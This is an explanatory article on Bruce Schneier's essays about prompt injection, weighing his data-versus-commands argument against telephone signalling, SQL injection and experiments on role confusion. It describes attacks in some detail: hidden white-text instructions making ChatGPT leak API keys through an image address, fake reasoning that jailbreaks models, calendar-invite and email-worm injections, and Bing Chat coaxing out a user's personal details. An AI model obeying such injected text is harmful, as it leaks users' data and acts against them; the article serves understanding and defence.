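# Bruce Schneier on prompt injection and the insecurity of large language models

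## Bruce Schneier, Crypto-Gram and what prompt injection is

Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and writer on computer security, has written repeatedly since 2023 about prompt injection, a way of attacking large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network that continues a sequence of text and, after further training, follows instructions it finds in that text. In a prompt injection attack, an outsider puts an instruction into something the model will read, such as an email, and the model carries it out. Schneier's central claim is that nobody can remove this flaw while a model receives data and commands through one channel. Some researchers disagree, and others think careful design can at least contain the damage.

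Schneier announced his newsletter in July 1998, introducing himself as the author of *Applied Cryptography*, the inventor of the Blowfish cipher and an "occasional crypto curmudgeon" (*Security Newsletter from Bruce Schneier*, Schneier, 1998). By February 2026 he had written 14 books, was a fellow and lecturer at the Harvard Kennedy School and at the University of Toronto's Munk School, and was chief of security architecture at Inrupt, according to the biography accompanying *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026).

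Crypto-Gram is Schneier's free newsletter, which has come out monthly since May 1998. In 2005, when it had over 120,000 readers, he explained that everything in it appeared first on his blog, though he often updated the longer essays before sending them out (Schneier, *Crypto-Gram*, 2005). LLMs are one of its many subjects. The contents page of Schneier's *Crypto-Gram Newsletter* lists 20 items for the November 2026 issue, including one on bloatware in car parts. Because Schneier reuses his work, the same text can appear in several places. His best-known essay on LLM security ran in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, and then on his blog. The site Security Boulevard syndicated his *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (2025).

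### How an LLM application assembles its input

Suppose a developer builds a program that summarises a person's email. The developer writes a fixed instruction to summarise the messages in a few sentences and list any deadlines. When the user asks for, say, a summary of the morning's mail, the program fetches the messages, which strangers may have written. It then pastes the instruction, the request and the messages into one long string. A tokenizer cuts the string into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number. The model receives a single row of numbers and replies by continuing it.

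The software developer Simon Willison (2022) wrote in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* that he found it somewhat surprising that people built products this way on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. His example of a translation service was a one-line instruction followed by the user's text. Large companies have worked similarly. In August 2024 a Reddit user found what look like Apple's prompts for its mail assistant in a test version of macOS. Willison reported in *163 posts tagged "prompt-injection"* that Apple's developers told the model that it helps the user respond to mail, limited replies to 50 words and asked it not to make up facts.

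Model suppliers do label the parts. OpenAI's interface, for instance, accepts the developer's instructions and the user's message in separate fields. But Willison pointed out in November 2023 that OpenAI's software then joins the fields into one stream, with special tokens between them. A special token is a reserved number that stands for something like "the user's turn starts here".

An email can sometimes contain a forged marker. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy warned in 2024 that tokenizers often convert the characters of a marker into the real special token, even in untrusted text. Developers can prevent this by using a safer setting. When Willison tested Microsoft's Phi-3-mini model, the marker for the assistant's turn became the single token 32001 by default, but six ordinary tokens under the safer setting.

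That repair stops forged markers but not an instruction written in plain English in an email. Schneier and colleagues write that the architecture has no boundary to enforce a distinction between trusted instructions and untrusted data, so the markers are only more input to the model. In June 2026 Willison described experiments in which models inferred the source of a text partly from its style. When the researchers reworded attacks to look less like the text that normally follows a given marker, the average success rate in their dataset fell from 61% to 10%, although the two versions meant the same thing to a human reader.

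### Prompt injection and its indirect form

Suppose one of the morning's emails contains a sentence asking the summariser to report that nothing needs attention. The model receives that sentence in the same sequence of tokens as the developer's instruction. If it complies, the user reads a false summary and has no reason to doubt it. The attack can do more harm if the program can also send mail. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, imagines a message asking the assistant to forward its owner's password-reset emails to an outside address and then delete them. LLMs do not behave identically from one run to the next, so the model may not comply every time. This makes the attack less reliable, but it also means that a few successful tests are weak evidence that a defence works.

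Prompt injection is an attack in which an LLM obeys text from an untrusted party as if it were a legitimate command. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text into the application. In an indirect injection, as in the email example, the text arrives in content that the LLM fetches or receives, such as a web page, an email or a shared document. The security researcher Ben Nassi (2023) distinguishes the two by whether the user is the attacker (direct) or the victim (indirect).

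Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022. A day earlier, Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3, asked to translate a sentence into French, obeyed the sentence instead of translating it. Goodside then added a warning that the text might contain tricks the model must not follow, but GPT-3 still obeyed the text. Willison argued that this was a security hole because people were already building software on the model. Within days, strangers used prompt injection on a recruitment startup's Twitter bot, which replied to any mention of remote work, and got it to disclose its instructions and threaten to overthrow the president.

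The name comes from SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In that attack, a program builds a database command by pasting in a visitor's text, such as a username, and the visitor types something that the database will execute as a further command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. Willison at first hoped for a similar remedy in LLMs, but by April 2023 he had concluded that it was "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on current architectures.

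Willison may not deserve sole credit for the term "prompt injection". In *Why AI systems might never be secure*, Willison (2025) quotes an account in *The Economist* that he "and others independently coined" it in the summer of 2022, but it was his post that September that spelled out the comparison with SQL injection.

### Why a jailbreak is something else

A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to get a model to break its maker's rules, for example by talking a chatbot into explaining how to build a bomb. It needs no third party, and the user gets what they asked for. Goodside's translation trick was not a jailbreak in this sense, because GPT-3 broke none of OpenAI's rules when it printed a silly phrase and only failed to follow the instruction to translate.

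Under Willison's definition, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, an attack is prompt injection only if an application has joined trusted and untrusted text. Many people still use "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" interchangeably. Willison has blamed the name he chose, because anyone who had never heard of SQL injection guessed that it meant feeding a bad prompt to a chatbot. Developers who think prompt injection means embarrassing chatbot output tend to regard it as the model vendor's problem, when their own users' data may be at stake.

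An attacker can combine prompt injection and jailbreaking by hiding a jailbreak in a web page that someone else's assistant will read. The distinction also matters when reading Schneier, because he has used "prompt injection" for attacks that are jailbreaks by these definitions.

### What Greshake and colleagues demonstrated

Goodside's examples involved people attacking a model they were using themselves. In February 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, considered attacks in which the user is innocent and the malicious instructions are in material the model retrieves. They introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for these attacks. They compared this with ordinary computer security, reasoning that if plain-language instructions work as programs, then letting a model process an untrusted web page is like running a stranger's code.

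They first tested the idea on mock applications built with OpenAI models. These could search, read the web page the user had open, fetch web addresses, read and send email, look up contacts and store notes. The applications used only content prepared in advance and could not reach any real system. The team also attacked two real products, Microsoft's Bing Chat and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. Bing Chat could read the current page through a feature of the Edge browser, so they hid instructions in a part of the page's code that visitors do not see.

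In one session, the researchers played a user who had asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, then asked personal questions. It obtained the user's name and occupation, journalist, and pressed the user to follow a link containing a code derived from the name, which would have sent the information to the attacker. The hidden instructions set the goal and told the model not to raise suspicion, but they suggested no topics or methods of persuasion, so the model generated its own.

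The mock applications showed what an attack can do when a model has tools. An email assistant read a poisoned message and forwarded it to the user's contacts, whose own assistants might then read it. Another application fetched new instructions from a mock attacker's server. A third saved part of the attack in its notes, and after a reset, the attacker regained control as soon as the user asked the application to consult those notes.

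Filtering did not help much. At the time, Bing Chat ended the conversation if a user typed in a jailbreak, but the same sort of text worked when it reached the model through a web page. In most cases the model then kept following the injected instructions for the rest of the session. The attack on Copilot was weaker, working in small examples but losing much of its effect inside larger programs.

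The paper demonstrates that such attacks were possible against a product on the market, but it does not measure how often they would succeed. It also establishes that injected text can steer a model from a distance because "the data and instruction modalities are not disentangled".

### When Schneier took up the subject

Schneier (2023) first posted about prompt injection on 7 March 2023, in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*. He recommended this paper in one sentence as "a good survey" and reproduced the abstract of its original version, which mentioned only the mock applications. He added no argument, but a commenter signing as Matthias U wrote that the networks and their training data would need built-in structure before a model could tell instructions from data.

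Schneier's other posts of 2023 contain more opinion, but not yet the argument he later became known for. On 19 July he recommended Gandalf, a game in which players try to make a chatbot reveal a password, and admitted to being stuck on level 7 (Schneier, *Crypto-Gram*, August 2023). *Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (Schneier, 2023), posted on 28 July, contains the abstract of a paper about instructions hidden in images and sounds, again with almost no comment.

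Three days later, in *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks*, Schneier (2023) discussed a method for generating strings of characters that, when added to a user's request, make a model answer questions it should refuse. The researchers had developed the strings on openly available models and found that some also worked on commercial ones. He quoted transfer rates from 2.1 percent for Claude-2 to 87.9 percent for GPT-3.5, and ended by doubting that "it'll ever be possible to fully secure LLMs against this kind of attack".

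This is the earliest of his statements that the problem may be permanent, but it is easy to read too much into it. Despite the post's title, the attack is a jailbreak, because the user adds the string. His reason also differs from his later one. He wrote that a company can block any particular string, but there are infinitely more. This argument is about the number of possible attacks, and it would also apply to many systems that keep data and commands apart.

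In September 2023, Schneier returned to LLMs in *LLMs and Tool Use*, written with the data scientist Nathan Sanders. They ended it by warning that an AI able to handle even simple tools will become vastly more powerful than the tools themselves. Schneier made his argument about data and commands only in May 2024, when he compared LLMs to the old telephone network in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*. Willison had already raised the underlying point by comparing prompt injection to SQL injection, as had the Greshake paper.

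His main texts on prompt injection, in order of date:

- 7 March 2023: blog post recommending the paper by Greshake and colleagues
- 4 March 2024: blog post on an email worm, among Schneier's *Entries Tagged "LLM"*
- May 2024: essay in *Communications of the ACM*
- April 2025: blog post on CaMeL, a proposed defence
- August 2025: blog post warning about AI agents
- October 2025: essay with Barath Raghavan
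- January 2026: second essay with Barath Raghavan
- 13 February 2026: essay on "promptware", with three co-authors
- November 2026: essay from his talk at DEF CON, a hacker convention

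## The argument that language models mix data with commands

Schneier's May 2024 essay *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* begins with telephones. In the 1960s, callers could get free calls by playing a 2,600 Hz tone into an AT&T pay phone. The phone hacker John Draper found that a toy whistle given away with breakfast cereal produced that pitch. Other people faked the tones that reported coins dropping or those that repair equipment used. AT&T could stop some of these tricks by changing its tones, complicating them or trying to keep them secret. It could not stop them all, because callers' voices and the commands to the switches travelled over the same line, an arrangement engineers call in-band signalling.

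Schneier says the trouble ended when Signaling System 7 (SS7), a 1980s standard, moved the commands to a separate channel that callers could not reach by whistling. He finds the same mixing of data and commands in two common software flaws, buffer overflows and SQL injection, and in LLMs. He repeats his 2023 point that a vendor can block individual attacks but never all of them, and this time explains that this is because data and commands share a channel.

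AT&T could separate data from commands in its telephone network, but Schneier argued that nobody can yet do so for an LLM. Mixing them also makes LLMs useful, since people want a model to adapt its behaviour to its input. Schneier therefore expected piecemeal defences, and advised engineers not to use an LLM where a more specialised system would do. For instance, a traffic camera that only reads licence plates is safer than a general model, because someone could hold up a sign telling the general model to ignore a car.

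### What the tone did and when AT&T moved it

The tone showed whether a line was free. *In-Band Single-Frequency Signaling* (Weaver and Newell, 1954) describes a system for AT&T's network in which a long-distance line carried a steady tone while idle and none while in use. A caller who whistled 2,600 Hz during a call therefore sent the signal for hanging up. The far switch dropped the call, but the caller was still connected to the line and could start another call. Schneier leaves out that the caller then had to send a number, either as pulses of the same tone or in the faster multifrequency tones that the network also used.

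AT&T's engineers put the signal in the voice channel so that it would work on any line good enough for speech, with no extra equipment along the way. They knew that a voice could accidentally trigger the receiver. In one series of observations they counted 69 false signals, including 48 from speech and two from an adult whistling. Speech usually contains many frequencies at once, so their main protection was to make the receiver ignore the tone if it detected much else alongside it. This helped prevent accidental signals, but the receiver couldn't distinguish a clean tone sent deliberately by a caller from one sent by a switch.

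AT&T moved its signalling out of band earlier than Schneier's mention of the 1980s suggests. In *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling*, Ritchie and Menard (1978) say the new system's first link, between Madison and Chicago, opened in May 1976. The system was almost identical to an international standard called No. 6, the predecessor of SS7. In a companion article, Dahlbom and Ryan describe a much earlier use of the idea, a 1922 trial that put the signals for lines between New York and Philadelphia on a separate telegraph circuit. That arrangement lasted through the 1940s.

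Fraud was only one reason for the change, and apparently not the main one. Ritchie and Menard also complained that connecting a call over several links could take 10 to 20 seconds, most of it signalling, and that every line needed expensive equipment at both ends. AT&T had invested heavily in electromechanical switches that suited the tones, and the new system became attractive only with electronic switching. So the company adopted a remedy it had long understood once doing so also made the network faster and more capable. LLM developers have no such remedy available, and if Schneier is right, a remedy would make their product worse.

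The separation was also less complete than Schneier implies. He writes that SS7 separated the commands sent between the phone and the switch from the voice line, but SS7 carried commands between switches. Most phones still sent dialled digits as tones over the voice line, and pay phones still reported coins by tone. Fraud with fake coin tones spread in the 1990s and died out only in the 2000s.

SS7 had its own weakness. Its designers assumed that only phone companies would be on the signalling network, so the switches did little to check who had sent a command. People who bought or otherwise obtained access could locate phones and divert text messages. In 2017 the German operator O2-Telefónica confirmed that thieves had intercepted customers' banking codes this way and emptied their accounts. A separate command channel keeps out people who can send only content, but somebody still has to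 control who may send commands, because even an LLM with a perfect command channel would obey someone who had stolen the user's password.

### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

CERT.at, Austria's national computer emergency team, traced the same history from the 2,600 Hz tone to LLMs in *Don't say "Jehova" to an LLM* (2025). One of its examples is a database search for a restaurant called Fred's Pizza. SQL, the database language, uses an apostrophe to mark where a piece of text ends. If a program pastes the name straight into its command, the database takes "Fred" as the name and tries to read the rest as SQL. An attacker does this on purpose, putting a harmful command after the apostrophe.

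In a parameterised query, the program sends the command with a blank where the name should go. The database works out the structure of the command before it puts the name in the blank. Because it never reads the name as SQL, no characters in the name can turn it into a command. CERT.at had seen no equivalent for LLMs.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C explains that a database handles commands and values by different rules, whereas an LLM only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. A developer therefore has nowhere to put a placeholder that would keep data separate from commands. David C thinks the comparison with SQL is dangerous because it encourages web developers to expect a similar cure. He would rather they thought of an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy", a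 program with powers that an outsider can trick it into misusing. On that view, developers should limit those powers. He does not say that a cure is impossible, only that there is "a good chance" there will never be one like SQL's.

### Whether the essay's examples happened

Schneier gives two examples of prompt injection as if both had occurred. In one, an email assistant receives a message with instructions to forward some of its owner's mail to a stranger and delete the evidence, "and it complies". This example comes from a hypothetical in Willison (2023), *Prompt injection*. The developer Justin Alvey had shown a prototype assistant that could read and send mail, and Willison asked what it would do with such a message but reported no test. The behaviour was plausible, since Greshake and colleagues had already got a mock assistant to forward a poisoned email.

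The other example is a car dealer's chatbot that someone tricked into "selling them a car for $1". This is half true. The AI Incident Database records, under *Chevrolet of Watsonville*, that in December 2023 a user got a dealer's chatbot to agree to everything he said, and then to a price of one dollar for a new Chevrolet Tahoe. The chatbot said the deal was legally binding, but the dealer did not consider it binding and nobody got a car, according to Motor1's *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots*. The Decoder reported that another customer pretended to be a manager at the dealership and talked the same chatbot down from $18,633 to $17,300 on a different car.

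### Where the reasoning is loose

Schneier writes that LLMs "self-modify based on their input data", which conflates training with prompting. Training changes a model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it responds to everything. A prompt affects only the current computation and doesn't change the weights, so the next conversation starts from the same model, unless the application has saved something from the last one. Schneier makes the same mistake when he counts malicious instructions in training data as prompt injection. He and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan correctly note in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (October 2025) that each run of a model "starts fresh".

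The argument can still hold after that correction, but it needs a better explanation of why the mixing is useful. A summary has to depend on an email's contents, just as a database search depends on the restaurant's name, but the summariser does not therefore have to obey the email. It is harder to separate data from commands when a user wants the model to act on what it reads, for example by following the installation steps in a document. CERT.at describes a chief executive who forwarded a phishing email to a secretary with the words "please handle this". The executive wanted the secretary to check the email, but the secretary did what it asked. The word "handle" would have been ambiguous even if the executive's instruction and the email had arrived through perfectly separate channels.

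The mixing of data and commands in one channel is also a poor explanation for many jailbreaks, which Schneier often treats as prompt injection. In January 2026 he gave the example of a chatbot that will not explain how to make a bioweapon but might include the same details in a story. That request comes from the user, who is entitled to give commands, so the model would still have to decide whether to refuse it even if it arrived over a separate, fully authenticated command channel. The argument does apply to jailbreaks in which the user imitates a more trusted source, such as the developer.

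Separating data from commands might not be enough even against third parties. Suppose an agent has to pay a supplier and finds a forged invoice with an attacker's account number. The invoice contains no command, and the agent can read every word correctly, do what its owner asked and still send the money to the attacker. Schneier and Raghavan wrote more generally in October 2025 that an AI that interprets its inputs accurately "can be fully corrupt".

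Buffer overflows are an earlier case of computers treating data as commands. In the classic version, an attacker sends more data than a program has made room for, and the excess overwrites the stored address of the code the processor will run next, so that it runs the attacker's data instead. Chip makers responded by letting systems mark areas of memory as data that the processor must never run. This separation of data and code made attacks harder but did not end them, because attackers began sending only a list of addresses, which made the processor run harmless pieces of the program's own code in a harmful order.

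### The drive-through worker

In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (January 2026), Schneier and Raghavan ask what a human worker has that an LLM lacks. They give the example of a drive-through customer who orders a cheeseburger and then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer, which no worker would do.

The essay describes three layers of human defence. People have instincts about tone, motive and risk, which make them especially careful about anything they cannot undo. They learn whom to trust by dealing with others, and emotions such as guilt and gratitude reward cooperation and punish cheating. Institutions also train them for particular jobs, so a fast-food worker knows the procedures and when to call a manager. Together these layers let people weigh what they see and hear against who is asking and what is proper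 in the situation. People also have an "interruption reflex", the essay's term for stopping to think again when something feels off.

They argue that an LLM reduces all this to similarities between pieces of text. A chatbot asked whether a fast-food worker should give a customer all the money will say no, but it cannot tell whether it is really working at the window or answering a hypothetical question. It also tends to answer when it should say it doesn't know, and to give answers that please the user.

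Schneier and his co-author attribute language models' overconfidence and eagerness to please to training choices, which developers could presumably make differently. They attribute the lack of an interruption reflex to deficient engineering. Resistance to prompt injection is harder to achieve, and they say it needs "fundamental advances in AI science". Until then, they would train a drive-through system narrowly on food orders and have it pass everything else to a manager.

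This explanation differs from the one in 2024 and casts some doubt on it. Workers hear their boss and their customers through the same channel too, so a shared channel cannot be the whole problem. But workers also have clues about who is speaking, such as a face, a uniform or a place behind the counter, and a customer cannot easily fake all of them. Schneier and Raghavan cite a case where human defences failed, in which a scammer in the 1990s and 2000s phoned fast-food restaurants, pretended to be a police officer and persuaded managers to strip-search employees. Because he telephoned, the managers lacked most of those clues and had little to judge him by except how he sounded.

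### From "someday" to "unsolvable"

Schneier's views on the flaw's permanence have varied. In the 2024 essay he wrote that "we can't separate an LLM's data from its commands", but predicted, "Someday, some AI researcher will figure out how". In October 2025 he and Raghavan wrote that prompt injection "might be unsolvable in today's LLMs", because no mechanism exists to mark which tokens have which privileges.

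The January 2026 essay contains both his strongest statement and one of his most cautious. It calls prompt injection "an unsolvable problem" that gets worse when AIs have tools, but in the next paragraph the authors say they "honestly don't know" whether anyone can build a one-channel LLM that is immune to it.

These statements are consistent only if "unsolvable" means unsolvable with present models, a qualification made earlier in the essay. That leaves a narrower claim than the headline version, namely that nobody knows how to make a model immune while commands and untrusted text share a channel. A one-channel model that reliably withstood determined attackers would refute this claim, but a new design that separated commands from untrusted text, which Schneier predicted in 2024, would not.

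### A test of how models recognise who is speaking

None of these essays contains an experiment. The closest thing to a direct test is *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), the source of the rewording result that Willison described in June 2026. The markers in a model's input give each part a role: system, user, the model's own reasoning, its answer, or the output of a tool such as a web browser. The experiments tested whether models rely on those markers or on something an attacker can imitate.

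The team measured this with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They trained the probes on identical passages of ordinary web text wrapped in each of the five role markers, so the probes could learn only how the markers affected that activity. They then tested the probes on a short conversation about gardening. Text from the model's reasoning scored 85% on average as reasoning with the correct markers and 83% with no markers. When the researchers marked the whole conversation as the user's words, the reasoning still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text.

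The same thing happened in a larger test with 200 real conversations and four open models. The researchers labelled users' messages as tool output, as in an indirect injection, but the messages still scored between 76% and 88% as user text and never above 20% as tool output.

To test whether this mattered for security, the team built an attack that imitates a model's reasoning. Another LLM writes a fake train of thought that justifies a harmful request, and the attacker adds it to the message. The six targets, all OpenAI models from 2025, complied with at most 4% of harmful requests sent alone or with standard jailbreaks, though the jailbreak figures came from OpenAI's own reports. With the fake reasoning, three of the models complied with more than 80%, and the GPT-5 models with between 17% and 52%. Absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked about as often as plausible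 ones (60% against 63%).

That experiment was a jailbreak, but the researchers also attacked agents through a web page. Each agent had to summarise the page and had access to a file of secrets. An ordinary command hidden in the page made the agent send out the file in 0 to 2% of attempts on most models, and 26% on the weakest. Adding fake reasoning raised the rate to between 56% and 70%.

In another 1,000 attempts, the team kept the command the same and varied the text around it, which sometimes just declared that the command came from the user. The customer who told the Chevrolet chatbot that he was a manager had used much the same trick. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the probes scored the command least like user text and 70% of the time when they scored it most like user text. These scores could predict the attack's success before the model produced any text.

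These results give a mechanism for the problem Schneier describes, because a good imitation of a source largely overrides the marker inside the model. Ye and colleagues point out that people can tell their own thoughts from someone else's speech because the two reach them in completely different ways, while a model receives both in one string. AT&T's receivers had a similar weakness because they also identified signals by their sound.

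The evidence is limited because the probes covered only four models, of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and a probe finds only one pattern of activity. It can show that imitation produces the same pattern as a real marker, but a model might also represent the true source in some way the probe misses. The markers also had some effect, since user messages looked a little more like tool output when labelled that way. The low success rate of ordinary hidden commands also needs explaining. Ye and colleagues think the models have memorised what familiar attacks look like, which would explain why the models failed against a new one.

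The experiments don't show that the weakness is permanent, either. Ye told *MIT Technology Review*, in an article that Slashdot excerpted as *A Fundamental Flaw Leaves LLMs Strikingly Vulnerable To Attack*, that there was "a real probability" that it was "fundamentally unsolvable". But the paper leaves open whether a different design or different training could give models an internal sense of who is speaking that an attacker cannot fake.

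## What Schneier says follows for AI agents, and what has happened

An email summariser that follows a stranger's instructions can mislead its user. An AI agent, which is an LLM that uses tools repeatedly to carry out a task with some independence, can also act on those instructions and then read more text. In their October 2025 essay, Schneier and Raghavan describe agents using the four-step loop into which US Air Force colonel John Boyd divided a fighter pilot's decisions: observe, orient, decide and act. An agent booking a trip runs a similar loop. It reads web pages, combines them with the information it already has, chooses its next step, fills in a form and reads the page that comes back.

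Boyd's pilots tried to get "inside" an opponent's loop by completing their own faster. Someone who writes a web page the agent reads can get inside its loop without being fast, because the agent takes the text as an observation. The agent can't simply avoid such pages, since its usefulness comes from searching the open web. Speed is also a weakness, because it leaves people less time to check what the agent is doing.

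### The risk at each step

While observing, an agent may encounter injected text or an image altered to fool it. Orienting means interpreting the observation using the model's training and the rest of its input. An attacker can corrupt this interpretation long in advance by planting material that developers will later collect as training data, with a trigger phrase that sets off the behaviour the attacker wants.

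An agent can make bad decisions because someone has tampered with the model's later training or, even without an attacker, because the model has learned to pursue a badly chosen goal. To act, the agent relies on tools, and its information about them comes mainly from their written descriptions. It can check that a request has the right form but not that the tool matches its description, so a tool labelled as a database query might send the database to a thief.

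Many of these risks aren't prompt injection, so separating data from commands would not remove them. But the loop makes injection worse in an agent than in a summariser. Each action produces something new to observe, so one bad page can affect every later step.

### Why memory preserves a compromise

A compromise can outlast a session because useful agents keep chat histories, notes and caches of earlier work. Schneier and Raghavan argue that there is no good way to handle this material after an attack. Summarising an old conversation carries the injected instruction into the summary, and wiping the memory also erases the user's legitimate work. If the owner keeps the memory, the agent may read the instruction again in every later session. Greshake and colleagues had shown this in 2023 with their note-taking application.

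The essay goes too far in concluding that such systems "can't forget attacks". A summary might leave the instruction out, and an owner who knows when the bad document arrived can delete everything saved since. But it is hard to find out when that happened, because an injected note can look like any other note.

### Fast, smart, secure

Schneier and Raghavan describe the resulting choice as a trilemma: "Fast, smart, secure; pick any two." A fast and smart agent acts on unverified material. A smart and secure agent is slow because it has to check everything, and they rule out using AI to do this. A secure and fast agent has deliberately limited abilities, like the licence-plate camera that Schneier recommended in 2024.

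This is a rule of thumb, and the essay supports it with neither proof nor measurements. The rule depends heavily on the claim that AI can't do the checking. If a program could reliably vet an agent's inputs and actions, the agent could be fast, smart and secure at once. People also make mistakes when they check, and a clerk might well approve a payment to the account number on a forged invoice.

### Integrity as the remedy

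Schneier's remedy is integrity, the assurance that nobody has wrongly altered data or how it is processed. Security specialists traditionally group integrity with confidentiality and availability, but he thinks they have neglected it. He and Davi Ottenheimer named four kinds, which the Berkman Klein Center's *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity* (2025) lists as input, processing, storage and contextual integrity. For an email agent, these would roughly mean that the message is genuine, the agent handles it correctly, nobody tampers with the agent's saved notes, and information goes only where it belongs.

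At a conference in March 2026, Schneier revived the word "integrous", which had been obsolete since the 17th century, for systems with this property. According to SC Media's *RSAC 2026* (2026), his everyday examples included double-entry bookkeeping and peer review. For AI he recommended authenticating sources, validating data, giving each program only the access it needs and strictly separating content from commands. But he has argued since 2024 that nobody knows how to make that separation inside an LLM, so part of his remedy depends on an unsolved problem.

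Authentication has limits as well. A digital signature can prove that an email came from a supplier and arrived unchanged, but not that an agent should do what it says. Schneier and Raghavan concede the difficulty when they ask, "how do you checksum a thought?" (A checksum is a number computed from data to reveal whether the data has changed.)

They also write that "we can't build reliable systems on unreliable foundations". A commenter on Schneier's blog objected that people rely on shops and hospitals, which are staffed by unreliable people. Bookkeeping and peer review support this objection, since in both, fallible people catch mistakes by checking one another's work. But this helps most when the checkers make different mistakes, and an attacker's text that fools one copy of a model will probably fool another.

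Schneier (2025) made a more concrete proposal in *Building Trustworthy AI Agents*, to keep people's personal data in stores separate from the AI systems that use it. Users could decide who sees which parts, review who has looked and correct errors. He disclosed that he works on such technology at Inrupt. A separate store could help with contaminated memory, because the owner could inspect and repair the record. But if an agent with permission to read the store followed instructions in a stranger's email, the store would not stop it from sending the data to that stranger.

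Schneier spoke at the Unprompted conference in San Francisco in late October 2026. In *AI Security* (Schneier, 2026), posted on 9 November, he wrote that his talk was about integrous AI and that he would post it once it was online. A video of an April lecture on integrity is already available through his *Talks* (2026). According to the lecture's abstract, AI systems need integrity before we can trust them "to take complex actions on our behalf".

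### "Zero agentic AI systems"

In August 2025, Schneier wrote, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." He was responding to a demonstration in which the security researcher Michael Bargury attacked ChatGPT while it was connected to a Google Drive account.

The document Bargury shared with the imaginary victim looked like a company's policy on meetings and also contained about 300 words of instructions in tiny white type. The victim asked ChatGPT to summarise a recent meeting, but the hidden instructions were to search the drive instead for API keys, which are passwords that programs use to reach other services. ChatGPT was then to add the keys to the web address of an image. Loading the image would send the address, including the keys, to the attacker's server.

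This showed that one product was vulnerable. Schneier's claim that "zero" agents are secure against such attacks is much broader. He cited no survey of agents, so the claim rests on his argument that every LLM mixes data with commands. It is easiest to defend if it means that no agent came with a guarantee of security. A commenter, Matthias Urlichs, replied that developers can fairly easily block this kind of theft. He thought it much harder to stop a hidden instruction that tells the AI not to report a proposal's obvious inconsistencies, because the damage is then in the answer itself.

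### The promptware kill chain

By February 2026 Schneier thought "prompt injection" was too narrow a name for such attacks. He and his colleagues proposed "promptware", meaning malicious software in the form of a prompt, and divided an attack into seven stages. Security specialists call such a sequence a kill chain, because a defender who stops one stage may stop the rest. One of the group's two main examples is *Invitation Is All You Need*, a study in which researchers attacked Google's assistant through a calendar invitation.

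| Stage | What the attacker achieves | In the calendar demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Gets text into the model's input | Instructions in the invitation's title |
| Privilege escalation | Gets the model to do what it would normally refuse | A delayed command to use a tool |
| Reconnaissance | Learns what data and tools the model can reach | Not shown |
| Persistence | Leaves the text where the model will read it again | The invitation stayed in the calendar |
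| Command and control | Sends the model new orders over the internet | Not shown |
| Lateral movement | Reaches other programs, devices or people | The assistant opened Zoom |
| Actions on objective | Does the intended harm | Zoom streamed video of the victim |

The victim had only asked about upcoming meetings. The assistant acts on the injected instruction only when the user later says something that triggers it. This delay got around a defence that bars an assistant from changing its plans while it is handling untrusted text.

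The other example is an email worm, which Schneier had called "neat" in March 2024. An email contained instructions for an assistant to copy the attacker's text, along with private data, into its later drafts. When the user sent one of those drafts, the recipient's assistant could pick up the text and do the same. According to the abstract Schneier reproduced, the researchers tested the worm with three models and hid the instructions in images as well as text. This demonstration also included no reconnaissance or command and control.

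Some of the stage names make these attacks sound more advanced than they were. "Persistence" meant that an invitation stayed in a calendar or an email stayed in an archive. In the calendar attack, "lateral movement" meant opening another program for the same user. The worm did reach new people, but only when somebody sent a message the assistant had drafted.

In the longer paper behind the essay, Schneier and colleagues analysed 36 studies and incidents. They report in the abstract that at least 21 attacks passed through four or more stages, but in the introduction they give the figure as at least 15. They also found that attacks had progressed from three stages to five in about three years. Because they chose prominent cases and counted researchers' studies together with real incidents, these figures show what is possible but not how often it happens. Co-author Ben Nassi had also worked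 on the worm and the calendar attack.

### Assume the attacker gets in

Schneier and his co-authors believe that nobody can fix prompt injection in current LLMs, so they advise defenders to assume that the attacker's text will get in and to block the later steps of the attack. For example, an assistant could ask the user before it starts a video call. A company could stop an agent from saving strangers' text in its memory or fetching new instructions from unknown web addresses.

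This resembles David C's advice to limit an LLM's powers, but it works better against some attacks than others. The paper acknowledges that an attacker can skip the jailbreak if the model would ordinarily do what the injected text asks, such as forwarding an email. Some attacks, such as the email that gets a summariser to report that nothing needs attention, leave almost nothing to block after the first stage.

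### Demonstrations, product flaws and victims

Bargury's document, the calendar invitation and the worm were all researchers' demonstrations, and more followed in 2026. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes how instructions scattered through a software library led coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI to run an attacker's code while checking the library for security problems.

In June 2025 the firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's files and mail. An outsider could send an email that caused Copilot to leak internal data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

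In February 2026 someone published a tampered version of the coding assistant Cline that installed a second AI agent on users' computers. People downloaded it about 4,000 times. Days earlier, the security researcher Adnan Khan had reported that an instruction in the title of a bug report could hijack Cline's automated helper and expose the credentials for publishing new versions. Khan said another person then used this weakness. The second agent was not itself malicious, so the attack did much less damage than the same access would have allowed.

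Other supposed cases are weaker. Schneier and his co-authors list agents "selling cars for a single dollar" among the tangible outcomes of promptware, but the Chevrolet dealer in that case never handed over the Tahoe.

### What scans of the web have found

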